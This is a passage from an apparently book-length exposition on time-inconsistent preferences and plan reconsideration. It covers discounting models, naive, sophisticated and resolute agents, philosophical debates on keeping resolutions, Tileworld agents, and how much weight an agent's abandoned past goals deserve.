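For the plan to remain the preferred one at every later review, this ratio must not change as $\tau$ advances. It must be a constant $\gamma$, which makes the weights $\lambda(n)=\gamma^n$. Strotz proved that no other weights based on distance in time have this property. If a person multiplies by 0.95 for each day of delay, they prefer the 110 dollars both when choosing today and when choosing on the thirtieth day. If they multiply by 0.9, they prefer the 100 dollars on both dates.

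Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by one plus its delay, fails this condition. On day 0, a reward on day 31 has 31/32 the weight of the same reward on day 30, but once day 30 arrives, it has only half. Economists often use a simpler present-biased model, which counts the present in full and multiplies everything later by an extra factor $\beta$ below one. The ratio between the weights of two future dates then stays constant until the nearer date arrives.

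Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the weights to depend on the agent's age as well. If an agent at step $k$ gives weight $d^k_t$ to a reward at step $t$, its plans are stable in every environment exactly when

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a scaling factor. The agent may start with any weights, however irregular, provided that it later uses the same ones up to scale. Counting every step equally up to a fixed last one satisfies the condition, so the robots in the earlier examples, which all plan for a set number of steps, are time-consistent.

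A planning horizon that moves forward with the agent can make its preferences inconsistent over time. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent cares only about the present step and the next. At every step it sees a larger reward one step ahead and waits, so it never collects anything. With constant-rate discounting, it would eventually take the reward. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon, though Lattimore and Hutter think serious trouble is rare because few games reward delay in this way. They also proved that small departures from consistent discount weights, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

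### Four ways to choose a film

*Sophisticated present bias* gives the example of a person who can see only one of three films: an OK one today, worth 6, a good one next week, worth 10, or a great one in two weeks, worth 16. The person counts any future film at half its worth, however long the wait, and can reconsider next week.

| | Value today | Value next week |
|---|---|---|
| OK film | 6 | – |
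| Good film | 5 | 10 |
| Great film | 8 | 8 |

A naive agent ignores its future change of preference. Today it prefers the great film, so it waits. But next week the good film is worth 10 to it and the great one is still worth 8, so it sees the good film.

A sophisticated agent plans around the change by backward induction, starting from the last choice. It predicts that next week it would take the good film, so it rules out the great film. That leaves the OK film, worth 6 today, and the good film, worth 5, so the agent goes to the OK film now.

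A precommitted agent binds itself. It might buy a ticket for the great film, so that giving it up next week would lose the agent more than 2, which is enough to stop it from choosing the good film. Odysseus bound himself more drastically by having his crew tie him to the mast, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A resolute agent also decides on the great film, and it keeps to that plan without being bound, even though next week it would rather see the good film. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, define a resolute plan as one that the agent doesn't modify even if its tastes change.

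| | Film seen | Value in full | Value judged today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Good | 10 | 5 |
| Sophisticated | OK | 6 | 6 |
| Precommitted | Great | 16 | 8 |
| Resolute | Great | 16 | 8 |

The sophisticated agent would give up as much as 2 today, the difference between 8 and 6, for a way to bind itself. The naive agent would give up nothing, because it already expects to see the great film. An agent's willingness to give something up for a restriction is therefore evidence of foresight. Strotz, for example, chose to receive his nine-month salary in twelve instalments, although this meant losing interest he could have used.

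Naive and sophisticated agents sometimes act alike. Selden and Wei cite Pollak's 1968 finding that someone who spreads spending over time, and whose utility in each period is the logarithm of that period's spending, spends the same amounts whether naive or sophisticated. The naive spender keeps revising the plan, while the sophisticated one expects those amounts from the start.

Backward induction also solves belief-state problems, but there it carries each value back unchanged. Here the agent chooses next week's film by next week's weights and then scores the result by today's, so the film that wins next week with a score of 10 is worth only 5 now. Lattimore and Hutter describe the agent as a series of players, one for each step, who each choose a single action by their own weights. They proved that there is always a plan from which no player would want to depart alone, but there may be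 several. The agent with the two-step horizon has two such plans, to collect at any odd step or to collect at any even step. If it expects its next self to collect, it should wait for 2/3, and if not, it should take 1/2 now. Even if it knows all its future preferences, it can't tell from them whether its next self will collect.

### When foresight makes things worse

In the film example, foresight helped the sophisticated agent by today's weights, scoring it 6 against the naive agent's 5. But it did worse than the naive agent when judged from a distance, with every film counted in full.

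With a fourth film, foresight makes the agent worse off by both standards. Suppose a masterpiece worth 26 arrives in three weeks. When the great film is showing, the agent will value it at 16 and the masterpiece at 13, so it will see the great film. A sophisticated agent foresees this a week earlier and would choose the good film, then worth 10, over the great one, then worth 8. Today it foresees that choice too, so it sees the OK film, worth 6, rather than wait for the good one, worth 5 today. The naive agent expects to see the masterpiece, waits two weeks, and then sees the great film instead. By today's weights that is worth 8, more than the 6 the sophisticated agent gets.

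An agent that expects to give in at the end has less reason to hold out just before the end, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) call this unwinding in *Doing It Now or Later*. A naive agent wrongly expects to hold out later, so it waits long enough to get something better.

With an unpleasant task, foresight has the opposite effect. *Sophisticated present bias* describes a library fine that is 10 dollars if paid today, 15 next week or 25 the week after, again with later costs counted half. The naive borrower plans to pay 15 next week, which feels like 7.50 today. Next week, paying 15 immediately feels worse than paying 25 a week later, which feels like 12.50, so the borrower delays again and pays 25. A sophisticated borrower knows that waiting means paying 25, which feels like 12.50 today, and so pays 10 immediately.

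O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that, for one-off tasks of this kind, a sophisticated person never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. Sophistication therefore reduces procrastination but makes people take pleasures too early. Even a very slight bias towards the present can do severe harm, but only to naive people facing immediate costs or sophisticated people facing immediate rewards. People seem to be partly sophisticated and partly naive. They join savings clubs that restrict them, yet keep predicting that tomorrow they will have the willpower to quit smoking.

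### Can it be rational to keep a resolution?

The resolute agent sees the great film without paying for a commitment device. But next week it has to pass up a film it then prefers, even though nothing stops it from going. Philosophers disagree about whether that can be rational.

McClennen's *Consequentialist constructions* (1990) compares four conditions on choice over time with the work of the economist Peter Hammond. Under simple reduction, an agent that picks a whole plan at once must value it by its possible outcomes. Coincidence requires the agent to reach the same outcome whether it chooses a whole plan at the start or decides step by step. Dynamic consistency requires it to carry out the plan it adopted. Separability requires it to make each later choice as if the problem had begun at that point.

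The naive agent violates dynamic consistency, because it plans to see the great film but then sees the good one. The sophisticated agent violates coincidence, because it would pick the great film if it could make every choice today. The resolute agent violates separability, because an agent that faced the same two options next week without a plan would choose the good film. The precommitted agent satisfies all four conditions by changing the options it will face.

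Hammond's principle that acts should be valued by their consequences seems to support separability. *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (Levi, 2012) quotes him as calling the principle "an almost unquestioned hypothesis" of modern decision theory. The films available next week and their effects are the same whether or not the agent made a plan, so on this view the plan shouldn't matter. McClennen replies that the way an agent chooses has consequences too, and insisting on separability leaves this agent with the OK film.

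The case against keeping the resolution has three premises:

1. A rational choice is one that serves the agent's own preferences.
2. The preferences that count are those it has when it acts.
3. Next week, the agent will prefer the good film.

It follows that next week the agent should see the good film. David Gauthier challenged this argument. He first asked which way of deciding serves an agent best, then called an act rational if that way recommends it. For example, two farmers whose fields ripen at different times would each rather exchange help than harvest alone, but the one who receives help first will have nothing to gain by returning it. If the other farmer foresees this, neither gets any help. A farmer who can be relied on to keep a promise therefore does better. Gauthier's test is whether keeping a promise or a resolution leaves the agent better off than if it had never made one.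 The film agent passes this test, since without a resolution it would have seen only the OK film.

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, argues that this extension from promises to temptation fails. Each farmer's preferences stay the same, so they give a fixed standard by which keeping promises works best. The film agent has no such standard because its preferences change, and next week's preferences will favor a way of deciding that lets it see the good film.

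Gauthier later pointed out that a tempted person usually still wants to resist similar temptations in the future. Thoma accepts this, but the tempted person would most prefer a rule that makes an exception just this once. The first two premises don't require people to treat similar occasions alike.

McClennen proposes that an agent should be resolute when this leaves its present and future selves, each judged by its own preferences, at least as well off as sophisticated choice would. Today's self and next week's self both prefer the great film to the OK one, so both gain by cooperating.

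Thoma's answer depends on what these selves are. If they are separate agents, next week's self never agreed to the arrangement. It is in the position of a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested half the field unasked, and who may have no reason to return the favour. If they are one agent, that agent has changed its mind about what it wants, and has no more reason to keep the resolution than a farmer has to force promised help on a neighbour who no longer wants it. McClennen's argument works only if the later self regards the resolution as its own and its new preferences do not override the old ones. Thoma sees no plausible way for both to hold.

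Resisting temptation may still be rational despite these objections. Thoma thinks it is better to reject the assumption that success is measured by what a person prefers at the moment. Those preferences may misrepresent what the person cares about. If the person cared most about the great film all along, seeing it is the rational choice even without Gauthier's and McClennen's arguments. If what the person cares about really shifts, those arguments still fail. Thoma allows one exception, when a person's deeper concerns support either preference equally well. Sticking to one preference can then prevent a result that is worse by both, such as settling for the OK film.

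Gauthier's argument can also lead to strange behaviour when preferences don't change at all. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a billionaire will pay a million dollars tomorrow morning to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, and whether the money is paid is settled before it is time to drink. Gauthier and McClennen hold that a person who did well to form the plan should drink. Many philosophers find that absurd, since drinking gains nothing. The case for keeping a resolution to see a better film is easier to accept, because the agent still gets something it values.

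Other accounts of plans are less demanding. Michael Bratman argues that a planning agent should consider how it will see things when the plan is over, and so should usually avoid changes it will regret. In more recent work, he suggests that a plan may put pressure on the agent to change its present preference rather than act against it. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that plans are essential. Someone who surfs the web before finishing a memo has to stop in time to finish it, but doesn't have to set the moment in advance. On their view, it is enough to pass up the most attractive way to spend the next minute often enough to get the memo done.

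### Making money from an inconsistent agent

A trader can exploit a naive agent that holds a ticket for the good film. Today the trader offers to swap it for a ticket to the great film for a fee of 1. The agent compares 8 − 1 with 5 and accepts. Next week the trader offers to reverse the swap for another 1, and the agent compares 10 − 1 with 8 and accepts again. The agent now has its original ticket and has paid 2 in fees.

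Philosophers use such cases, known as money pumps or Dutch books, to argue that the preferences behind them are irrational. The usual example is circular preferences. Someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dollar for each exchange, and after three exchanges will have the original computer and three dollars less.

Foresight can prevent the exploitation. A sophisticated film-goer expects to pay for the second exchange, so it keeps its ticket, because making the first exchange would leave it with 5 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if someone's preferences are circular, a trader can arrange the offers so that they lose money even if they correctly anticipate every offer.

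A second reply comes from economists who study ordinary markets. Laibson and Yariv proved in 2007 that market trading can't exploit people in this way, even though their tastes change, if everyone knows all present and future prices and values each period's consumption separately. Selden and Wei give other conditions that rule out such exploitation. In Laibson and Yariv's counterexample, a person's tastes in the second period depend on what they consumed in the first. The person leaves part of their wealth unspent, and gains from this only through its effect on what their later self chooses.

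It also isn't clear that vulnerability to a trader means the preferences themselves are at fault. A resolute agent with the same weights would accept the first exchange and refuse the second, so the trader's profit depends on how the agent handles its preferences. An agent that learns may also pay to change tickets and later pay to change back. Each exchange is reasonable given the agent's evidence at the time, and a trader who knows no more than the agent can't be sure that the second will follow. In the film example, the trader can count on the second exchange because the agent's reversal is predictable. That predictability is also why the reversal fails the earlier test for learning.

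### Temptation and lasting change

So far the change of preference has been temporary. When the great film starts, it is worth 16, and the agent is glad to have waited. Suppose instead that someone saves for years to buy a boat and then permanently loses interest in sailing. They may have foreseen this, perhaps because it happened to everyone they knew, so predictability alone doesn't distinguish a lasting change from temptation.

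The arguments for resoluteness are much weaker here. Bratman's appeal to later regret gives the saver no reason to buy the boat, because the person who ends up with it won't want it. A tempted person's preference soon passes, and Thoma takes this as evidence that their underlying goal never changed. That evidence is missing when the old preference doesn't come back. Whether a preference the agent has permanently given up still gives it some reason to act is a separate question that doesn't depend on the agent's future satisfaction.

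Precommitment is riskier for the same reason. A binding contract protects the film-goer from a bad week, but it might commit the saver to owning a boat for life. Strotz thought that people bind themselves less often than his theory would suggest because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open. He proposed letting people make binding choices that take effect only after a couple of years. People choosing that far ahead aren't swayed by the pull of the present, so their judgement is as good as anyone's. This is a sensible way to deal with temptation, but the delay doesn't help someone whose values will have changed by then.

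It can be hard to tell which of a person's conflicting preferences should take priority. DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics* bases resolute choice on a stable commitment that the person endorses on reflection. Joe is committed to his health but knows that the cake in a cafeteria will tempt him. A sophisticated Joe drinks a litre of water first to dull the craving, while a resolute Joe chooses the fruit without the discomfort of drinking the water. Infante and colleagues, whom DesRoches discusses, point out that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. If he does, it isn't obvious that his concern for his health should override his desire for the cake.

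The calmer preference is also not always the better guide. Thoma cites an example from Chrisoula Andreou of a woman who carefully decides against pain relief in childbirth, then asks for it during labour. Even if her new preference is temporary and entirely predictable, it may reflect what she cares about better than her earlier plan did.

### Inferring preferences from lapses

These problems also arise for a machine that learns what people want by watching what they do. If it assumes that people choose what they value most, apart from random mistakes, it will infer that a daily smoker who wants to quit values smoking. Evans and colleagues built a method that also infers whether the person is time-inconsistent and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated.

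Their agents divide the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1+\kappa d$, where $\kappa$ sets how steeply they discount. When an agent plans action $a$ in state $s$, at a delay of $d$ steps, it calculates

$$EU_d(s,a)=\frac{U(s,a)}{1+\kappa d}+\mathbb{E}\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where $U$ is the value of the step itself, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The two types differ only in how they predict $a'$. The naive agent assumes that its next self will discount as if still $d+1$ steps away, and so will share its present ranking. The sophisticated agent sets that delay to zero, because its next self will be choosing in its own present. Both types usually take the action with the highest value, with some random error.

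A simplified version of the walk to the vegetarian café shows how much a lapse can reveal about preferences. Let the café be worth $C$ and the doughnut shop $D$, with $\kappa=1$ and no random error. The shop is four steps from the start and the café two steps beyond it. At the start their discounted values are $D/5$ and $C/7$, so a naive walker sets out for the café if $C$ is above $1.4D$. Beside the shop the values are $D$ and $C/3$, and the walker goes in if $C$ is below $3D$. A naive walker who sets out for the café but ends up with a doughnut must therefore value the café between 1.4 and 3 times as much as the shop. Suppose there is also a nine-step route to the café that avoids the shop. A sophisticated walker takes it only if $C/10$ exceeds $D/5$ and $C$ is below $3D$, so taking the detour shows that $C$ lies between $2D$ and $3D$.

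The full method starts with a range of possible values for each restaurant, beliefs about which places are open, discount rates, levels of random error and types of planner. It then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations make the observed path likely. The same long route to the café might mean that the walker was avoiding doughnuts, or that they were heading for a noodle shop they didn't know was closed.

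To compare these inferences with people's, Evans and colleagues ran the test with 120 people who knew the walker's history, and also asked 31 people to explain the lapse and 40 to explain the detour in their own words, without giving them any background. They sorted the answers into false beliefs, ordinary preferences, time inconsistency and other explanations. The method and the human judges agreed on the three most plausible explanations for each path, and both ranked time inconsistency below false beliefs and ordinary preferences. The method ranks it low because, as in the simplified walk, time inconsistency produces such a lapse or detour only when the values of the café and the doughnuts fall within a narrow range.

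In the last test, 50 people saw the same walker three times. The walker went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. A method that ignores time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as an error. The new method gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and a higher probability if it assumed large random errors were less likely. Of the 50 people, 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the café.

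This is thin evidence for the agreement that Evans and colleagues report. An even split is within their margin of error of 7 percentage points, and the share of people who choose an answer is a different quantity from one observer's confidence in it. The result does count against the idea that people simply infer the preference from the more frequent choice, since about half of them didn't. It can't show whether they were right about the walker, because the walker was a drawing and had no actual preferences to check their answers against.

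## When to reopen one's own plan, and what an abandoned goal still counts for

Someone who has decided to go to the theatre may find on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby. They couldn't plan for this because they didn't foresee it. If they came alone, they can change their plan without anyone else losing anything. They still have to decide whether to reconsider, because thinking takes time and may only lead them back to the same plan.

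These examples come from Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). Bratman attributes to Donald Davidson the view that an intention is like an interim report on what seems best so far, so it doesn't constrain someone whose information has changed. Bratman thinks this view overlooks why people form intentions in advance. They often can't deliberate properly at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate what they do at different times. An intention they reconsidered at every piece of news would help with neither.

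Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He has settled whether to fly, but he now has other questions to answer, such as how to get to the airport. His other plans limit his options. He is meeting a friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only has to compare the taxi and the bus. By Sunday several smaller plans depend on the flight, and he would have to check them all again if he reconsidered flying.

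Some news, such as the theatre having closed, makes it irrational to go on intending to see a play. Other news, such as another good review, gives no reason to reconsider. For cases in between, such as finding out that the tickets are expensive, Bratman asks whether reconsidering would change the plan and, if so, whether the improvement would be worth the effort of reconsidering. If the improvement wouldn't be worth it, the person does better to carry out a plan that they would have dropped on reflection.

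People can't work out every time whether to reopen a plan, since that would take much of the effort they are trying to save, so they rely on habits. For Bratman, a habit of leaving questions closed is reasonable if it serves the person's desires well enough in the long run. One benefit is being able to count on oneself. Someone starting to write a book will accept the early sacrifices more readily if they know they won't treat every difficulty as an excuse to stop.

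A habit that works well overall can still give the wrong answer in a particular case. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised this objection to moral rules, arguing that keeping a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good is "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman replies that habits of reconsideration apply only when the answer isn't obvious. If someone can see that changing the plan is worth the trouble, and has no special reason to distrust their own judgement, they should reconsider. He suspects that the designer of a planning machine doesn't need this exception, because the designer can install whichever policy works best over many cases.

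Bratman works out his account for changes in belief and assumes that the person's basic desires stay the same. Reconsidering a plan takes just as much effort when the desires have changed, but it is less clear which desires to use in judging whether the new plan is an improvement.

### Reconsidering and revising

Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions meant to withstand desires that the person expects to have later. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. Keeping a resolution can be unreasonable too. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after one day the thirst is far worse than they had imagined, carrying on would be mere stubbornness.

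Holton doesn't give a complete list of good reasons to reconsider. Feldman (2013), in *Weakness of Will*, mentions new information, future suffering, and the discovery that the plan is no longer possible. Feldman also describes an untrained person who has strung a tightrope between two buildings and is about to walk across. On Feldman's account, it would be reasonable to stop and test whether the rope can bear their weight, but probably not to stop out of sudden fear. The second verdict is doubtful, since fear may be a sensible response to such a dangerous plan.

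Much of Holton's account depends on the difference between reconsidering a plan and revising it. He describes a young, fit smoker who has good reason to give up soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. She has a reason to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop today, but not if she has resolved to stop next week, so the resolution seems to create a reason out of nothing. Holton answers that it gives her a reason not to reopen the question. Once she has reopened it, the resolution is one consideration among many and may not be decisive.

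Holton's lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), apply the distinction to a case without temptation. A ship's defenders know that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. They could calculate the attacker's exact position and fire one missile, but they expect other attacks that will need their attention, so they decide to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the time comes. If they stopped to calculate, they would find that one missile was enough and would change the plan, but they chose the barrage to avoid that calculation. Holton concludes that it isn't irrational to leave the question closed, although it would be irrational to reconsider, decide that a change would be better, and then not make it.

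Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, doubts that a resolution can keep a question closed under pressure. In Holton's later work, a resolution combines an intention to do something with an intention not to reconsider that intention. Suppose a viewer has resolved to turn off the television and work, but badly wants to see the next episode. If the only reasonable way to watch it is to reopen the decision, reopening it will look as attractive as the episode does. The temptation therefore weakens both intentions. Holton answers that people resist by using willpower, which takes effort and can run out. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. The dispute doesn't settle whether people should keep a question closed.

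A resolution also has a justification that an ordinary plan lacks. As Ginet points out in a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, someone who resolves to resist a temptation already regards the change of mind they expect as a mistake. They have formed no view in advance of a change they did not foresee. Holton also defends a general habit of not reconsidering without new information, but the theatre-goer has new information. The only remaining reasons not to reconsider are the effort of thinking again and the disruption to other plans.

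### Bold and cautious agents

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on its surroundings. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) measured this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles where holes appear and disappear. An agent scores points by reaching a hole before it vanishes. Cautious agents replan after every step, bold agents only after finishing their current plan, and others after a fixed number of steps. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long planning took, then compared the agents' scores with the points available.

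Replanning slows a cautious agent considerably. If making a plan takes as long as two steps, a bold agent, which plans only once, covers an eight-step route in the time of 10 steps. An agent that replans every four steps takes 12, and one that replans before every step takes 24.

Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where the cautious ones spent their time confirming plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better in fast-changing worlds, because the bold ones kept walking towards holes that had disappeared and ignored better new ones. Planning time also matters, since an agent that could plan instantly would lose nothing by replanning at every step. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that responded to particular events, and found that replanning when the target hole disappeared made a bold agent more effective without the delays of constant replanning.

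In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani argues that the passage of time is a crude reason to reconsider, and that agents should respond to changes in the world or in themselves. Pollack and Ringuette's earlier Tileworld agent did this by comparing points, reopening its plan if another hole was worth more than its current target by at least a set margin. This takes little computation, but it ignores everything except points. For example, an agent that needs only one more point to reach its goal should consider a small hole right beside it, even while walking towards a large one.

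Later methods let the agent adjust how often it reconsiders. Ideally, it would reconsider exactly when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change of plan, but it can't know that without doing the planning. Cariani describes a substitute devised by Schut and colleagues. The agent divides its average distance from all the cells on the grid by the number of holes it estimates have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is larger than the distance to its target, it carries on. Suppose the target is six steps away and the average distance is eight. The agent keeps its plan if one new hole has appeared, since 8 is larger than 6, but reconsiders if there are two, since the result drops to 4. It therefore reconsiders more often when the world changes quickly, and nobody has to set its boldness in advance.

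Cariani objects that the estimate is a poor guide to what deliberation is worth because it leaves out the value of the holes and how close the new ones are. His own rule generalises Pollack and Ringuette's. The agent reconsiders when an alternative is much better than the current plan in any respect it can check with little or no effort, such as points or distance. Each respect has its own threshold. He hasn't tested the rule in simulation. Van Zee and Icard's *Intention Reconsideration as Metareasoning* instead models Tileworld as an MDP and develops several strategies for deciding when to reason again.

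### What switching is worth

When the reward function changes, the same comparison of benefits and costs gives a rule for switching. The agent is in state $s_t$, partway through policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Let $V_{\text{new}}(\pi,s_t)$ be the total it can expect from now on under the new reward function if it follows $\pi$, and let $c$ be the cost of replanning. It should switch if

$$\max_\pi V_{\text{new}}(\pi,s_t)-V_{\text{new}}(\pi_{\text{old}},s_t)>c$$

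Suppose the old goal is now worth 5 and is three steps away, while the new goal is worth 12 and is nine steps away. Each step subtracts 1. Finishing the old plan gives 5 − 3 = 2, and going to the new goal gives 12 − 9 = 3. Switching gains 1, so if replanning subtracts 2, the agent should finish the old plan, even though it now values the new goal more than twice as highly. Under Cariani's rule, the agent might well have reconsidered, because the difference of 7 between the goals is easy to see, while comparing the routes takes more work.

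The agent may already have taken seven steps towards the old goal. If it counts those steps, its total is −5 for finishing and −4 for switching, so the difference is still 1. Past effort doesn't change the comparison, just as the penalty for the first cell didn't at the gate. Letting it affect the decision is what economists call the sunk-cost fallacy.

But the seven steps also moved the agent, and its position does affect the decision. Suppose it is in a straight corridor, with the old goal ten steps to the right of where it started and the new goal two steps to the left. The gain from switching depends on when its reward function changes:

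| Steps already taken | Finish the old plan | Go to the new goal | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Each step brings the agent closer to the old goal and further from the new one, so the gain from switching falls by 2. With a penalty of 2 for replanning, the agent should switch if the change comes by the sixth step, but not later. An agent that carries on after the seventh step is responding to its current position, though an observer might think it is continuing because of the effort it has already made.

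Past effort can also be evidence. An author who has finished two pages of a book in a year has learned something about how long the rest will take. This belongs in the estimate of the time and effort still needed, and the wasted year doesn't need to be counted separately. Holton notes that people trying to quit smoking may also hold out because giving in would waste the suffering they have endured. Even if this reasoning is mistaken, it may help them keep a resolution that is good for other reasons.

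The rule as written assumes that the agent knows how much it would gain before it replans. Usually it has only a rough estimate, which planning would improve. Suppose the route to the new goal is equally likely to take 5 steps or 13, and planning will show which. The average is still 9, so the gain still looks like 1. But if the route turns out to be short, the agent can switch and gain 5, and if it is long, the agent can finish the old plan and lose only the 2 that planning takes. The expected gain is 2.5, which is more than the 2 lost by planning, so the agent should replan. An agent that compares only averages will sometimes keep its plan when it should replan, for the same reason that the mean-reward planner did not wait.

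### When neither goal is better

A switching rule needs a single measure for both goals, and people don't always have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, for whom a six-day beach holiday with her children is neither better nor worse than a two-month painting course. The two aren't equally good either, because then adding a seventh day would make the holiday better than the course, and for Kay it doesn't.

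Kay could enrol on the course, pay a deposit that uses up the money for the seventh day, and then choose the six-day holiday. Neither choice was unreasonable, yet she ends up with a day less of holiday than if she had chosen it at the start. The encyclopedia illustrates this with John Broome's account of Abraham, who might set out to sacrifice Isaac and then turn back at the foot of the mountain. By then he has badly damaged his son's trust, so turning back is worse than never having left, though it may be no worse than going on.

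In cases like Kay's, leaving a settled question closed saves thought and also keeps her from drifting between goals and losing something at each change. The switching rule can protect an agent with a numerical reward in the same way, because the deposit lowers the holiday's score. Kay can also see that the deposit has made the holiday less attractive, but that doesn't tell her which of the remaining options to choose.

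### Wishes one no longer has

The switching rule scores both plans with the new reward function and gives the old reward function no weight. But if people should care about their future preferences, which they don't have yet, then the fact that an agent no longer has its old goal may not be enough reason to ignore that goal.

Derek Parfit raised this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet. This wish wasn't conditional on his still having it later, unlike a wish to swim this evening if one still feels like it then. Now he no longer wants to write poems, though he hasn't decided that poetry is worthless. Most people would say that the old wish gives him no reason to write any. But prudence is often said to require equal concern for every part of one's life, and on that view a wish shouldn't lose its force merely because it is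 in the past.

A defender of prudence can object that the old wish depended on ideals the person has since given up, and that nobody has to act on ideals they reject. Parfit replies that, by the same argument, a young radical who expects to become conservative would have no reason to provide for the wishes they will have later. If present ideals decide which desires count, prudence no longer requires equal concern for every part of a life.

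People do care less about some things once they are past. The encyclopedia describes a variation on another of Parfit's cases, in which you wake in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either you had a painful ten-hour procedure yesterday, or you will have a painful nine-hour one tomorrow. Most people would hope they had the longer one yesterday. This gives little support to ignoring former goals, because past pain can't be relieved, but the poems could still be written.

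Parfit's young Russian tries to make his present ideals bind his later self. He will inherit large estates in several years and, as a socialist, intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

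An obvious objection is that he hasn't ceased to exist. The older man has the same body and most of the same memories, and he may think that he was naive at twenty-three and has since learned better. Parfit replies that the ties between different stages of a life can weaken, and that we can describe this by speaking of an earlier and a later self. His wife could reasonably believe that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. That explains why she might refuse, but it doesn't show that the older man himself has any reason to give the land away. The more completely he has become someone else, the harder it is to say why the young man's plans should bind him. According to the encyclopedia, if someone has changed so much that no lasting concerns remain, inconsistency over time may be inevitable.

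### Giving past selves a share

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which an agent should score its options by a weighted average of how its past, present and future selves value them. The agent has some freedom in setting the weights, and may give more weight to selves that are closely connected to its present self.

The person who saved for a boat and then lost interest in sailing can spend the money on the boat or on a garden. Suppose the former self valued the boat at 10 and the garden at 2, while the present and future selves value them at 1 and 6. If the former self has weight $w$, the boat scores

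$$10w+1(1-w)=1+9w$$

and the garden scores $2w+6(1-w)=6-4w$. The boat wins only if $w$ is above 5/13, or about 0.38. With a smaller weight, the old wish makes the decision closer without changing it.

Pettigrew argues that past selves deserve some weight because they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. The saver has this money only because a former self went without things for years, and someone who benefits from another's sacrifice owes some regard to what the other person wanted. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy because the years of saving give the former self a claim to influence how the money is spent, without making the boat any more valuable.

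Weighing one self's values against another's requires a common scale, which is hard to establish. Doubling all the former self's numbers wouldn't have altered any choice it made, but the boat would then be the better choice at any weight above 5/21, or about 0.24. At a weight of 0.3, the right choice therefore depends on the scale. One response is to use something whose value hasn't changed, such as relief from a particular pain, as the unit for every self. That works for a saver who has merely lost interest in sailing, but it is less convincing for the Russian, who may no longer value anything quite as he used to.

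### Experiences that change what one wants

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that we can't work out the value of some choices in advance. Someone who has never had a child can't know what having their own will be like. If the value of becoming a parent depends largely on what it is like, they can't calculate beforehand whether it is worth doing. The experience may also change what they care about most, so they can't choose by their present preferences with much confidence. Paul suggests that they can instead decide whether they want to discover what such a life is like and who they will become.

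Critics reply that not knowing a value is an ordinary problem of uncertainty. Other people have had children and reported how it went, so a prospective parent can assign a probability to each way it might turn out and take the average, as the robot does over its possible reward functions. Paul doesn't deny that such evidence exists, but she argues that someone who decides a central question of their life from statistics about strangers is no longer deciding it from their own point of view. The reports also come from people changed by the experience, who judge parenthood by the standards of parents.

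That last point is harder for her critics to answer. If nine in ten parents are glad they had children, that is good evidence about how a new parent will feel, but it doesn't settle whether someone still choosing should adopt the new parent's standard. They may learn that they would be happy to have abandoned their present plans and still not know how much that future happiness should count against those plans.

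### Being wrong and becoming different

Suppose the saver takes a short trip and finds that sailing makes them violently seasick. They still want to enjoy being at sea. Like the robot that found the crowd, they would have approved of the change if they had known at the start. An old preference that rested on a mistake should get no weight of its own, so the switching rule applies unchanged.

If the saver has simply stopped caring about the sea, the former self would object, as Alice's might. Giving the former self even a small weight can then change a close decision. In the example with the two goals, suppose the old reward function scored the old goal at 15 and the new goal at 12. With a weight of $w$ on the old function, the gain from switching falls from 1 to $1-10w$, so a weight of 0.1 reduces it to zero even before replanning is counted.

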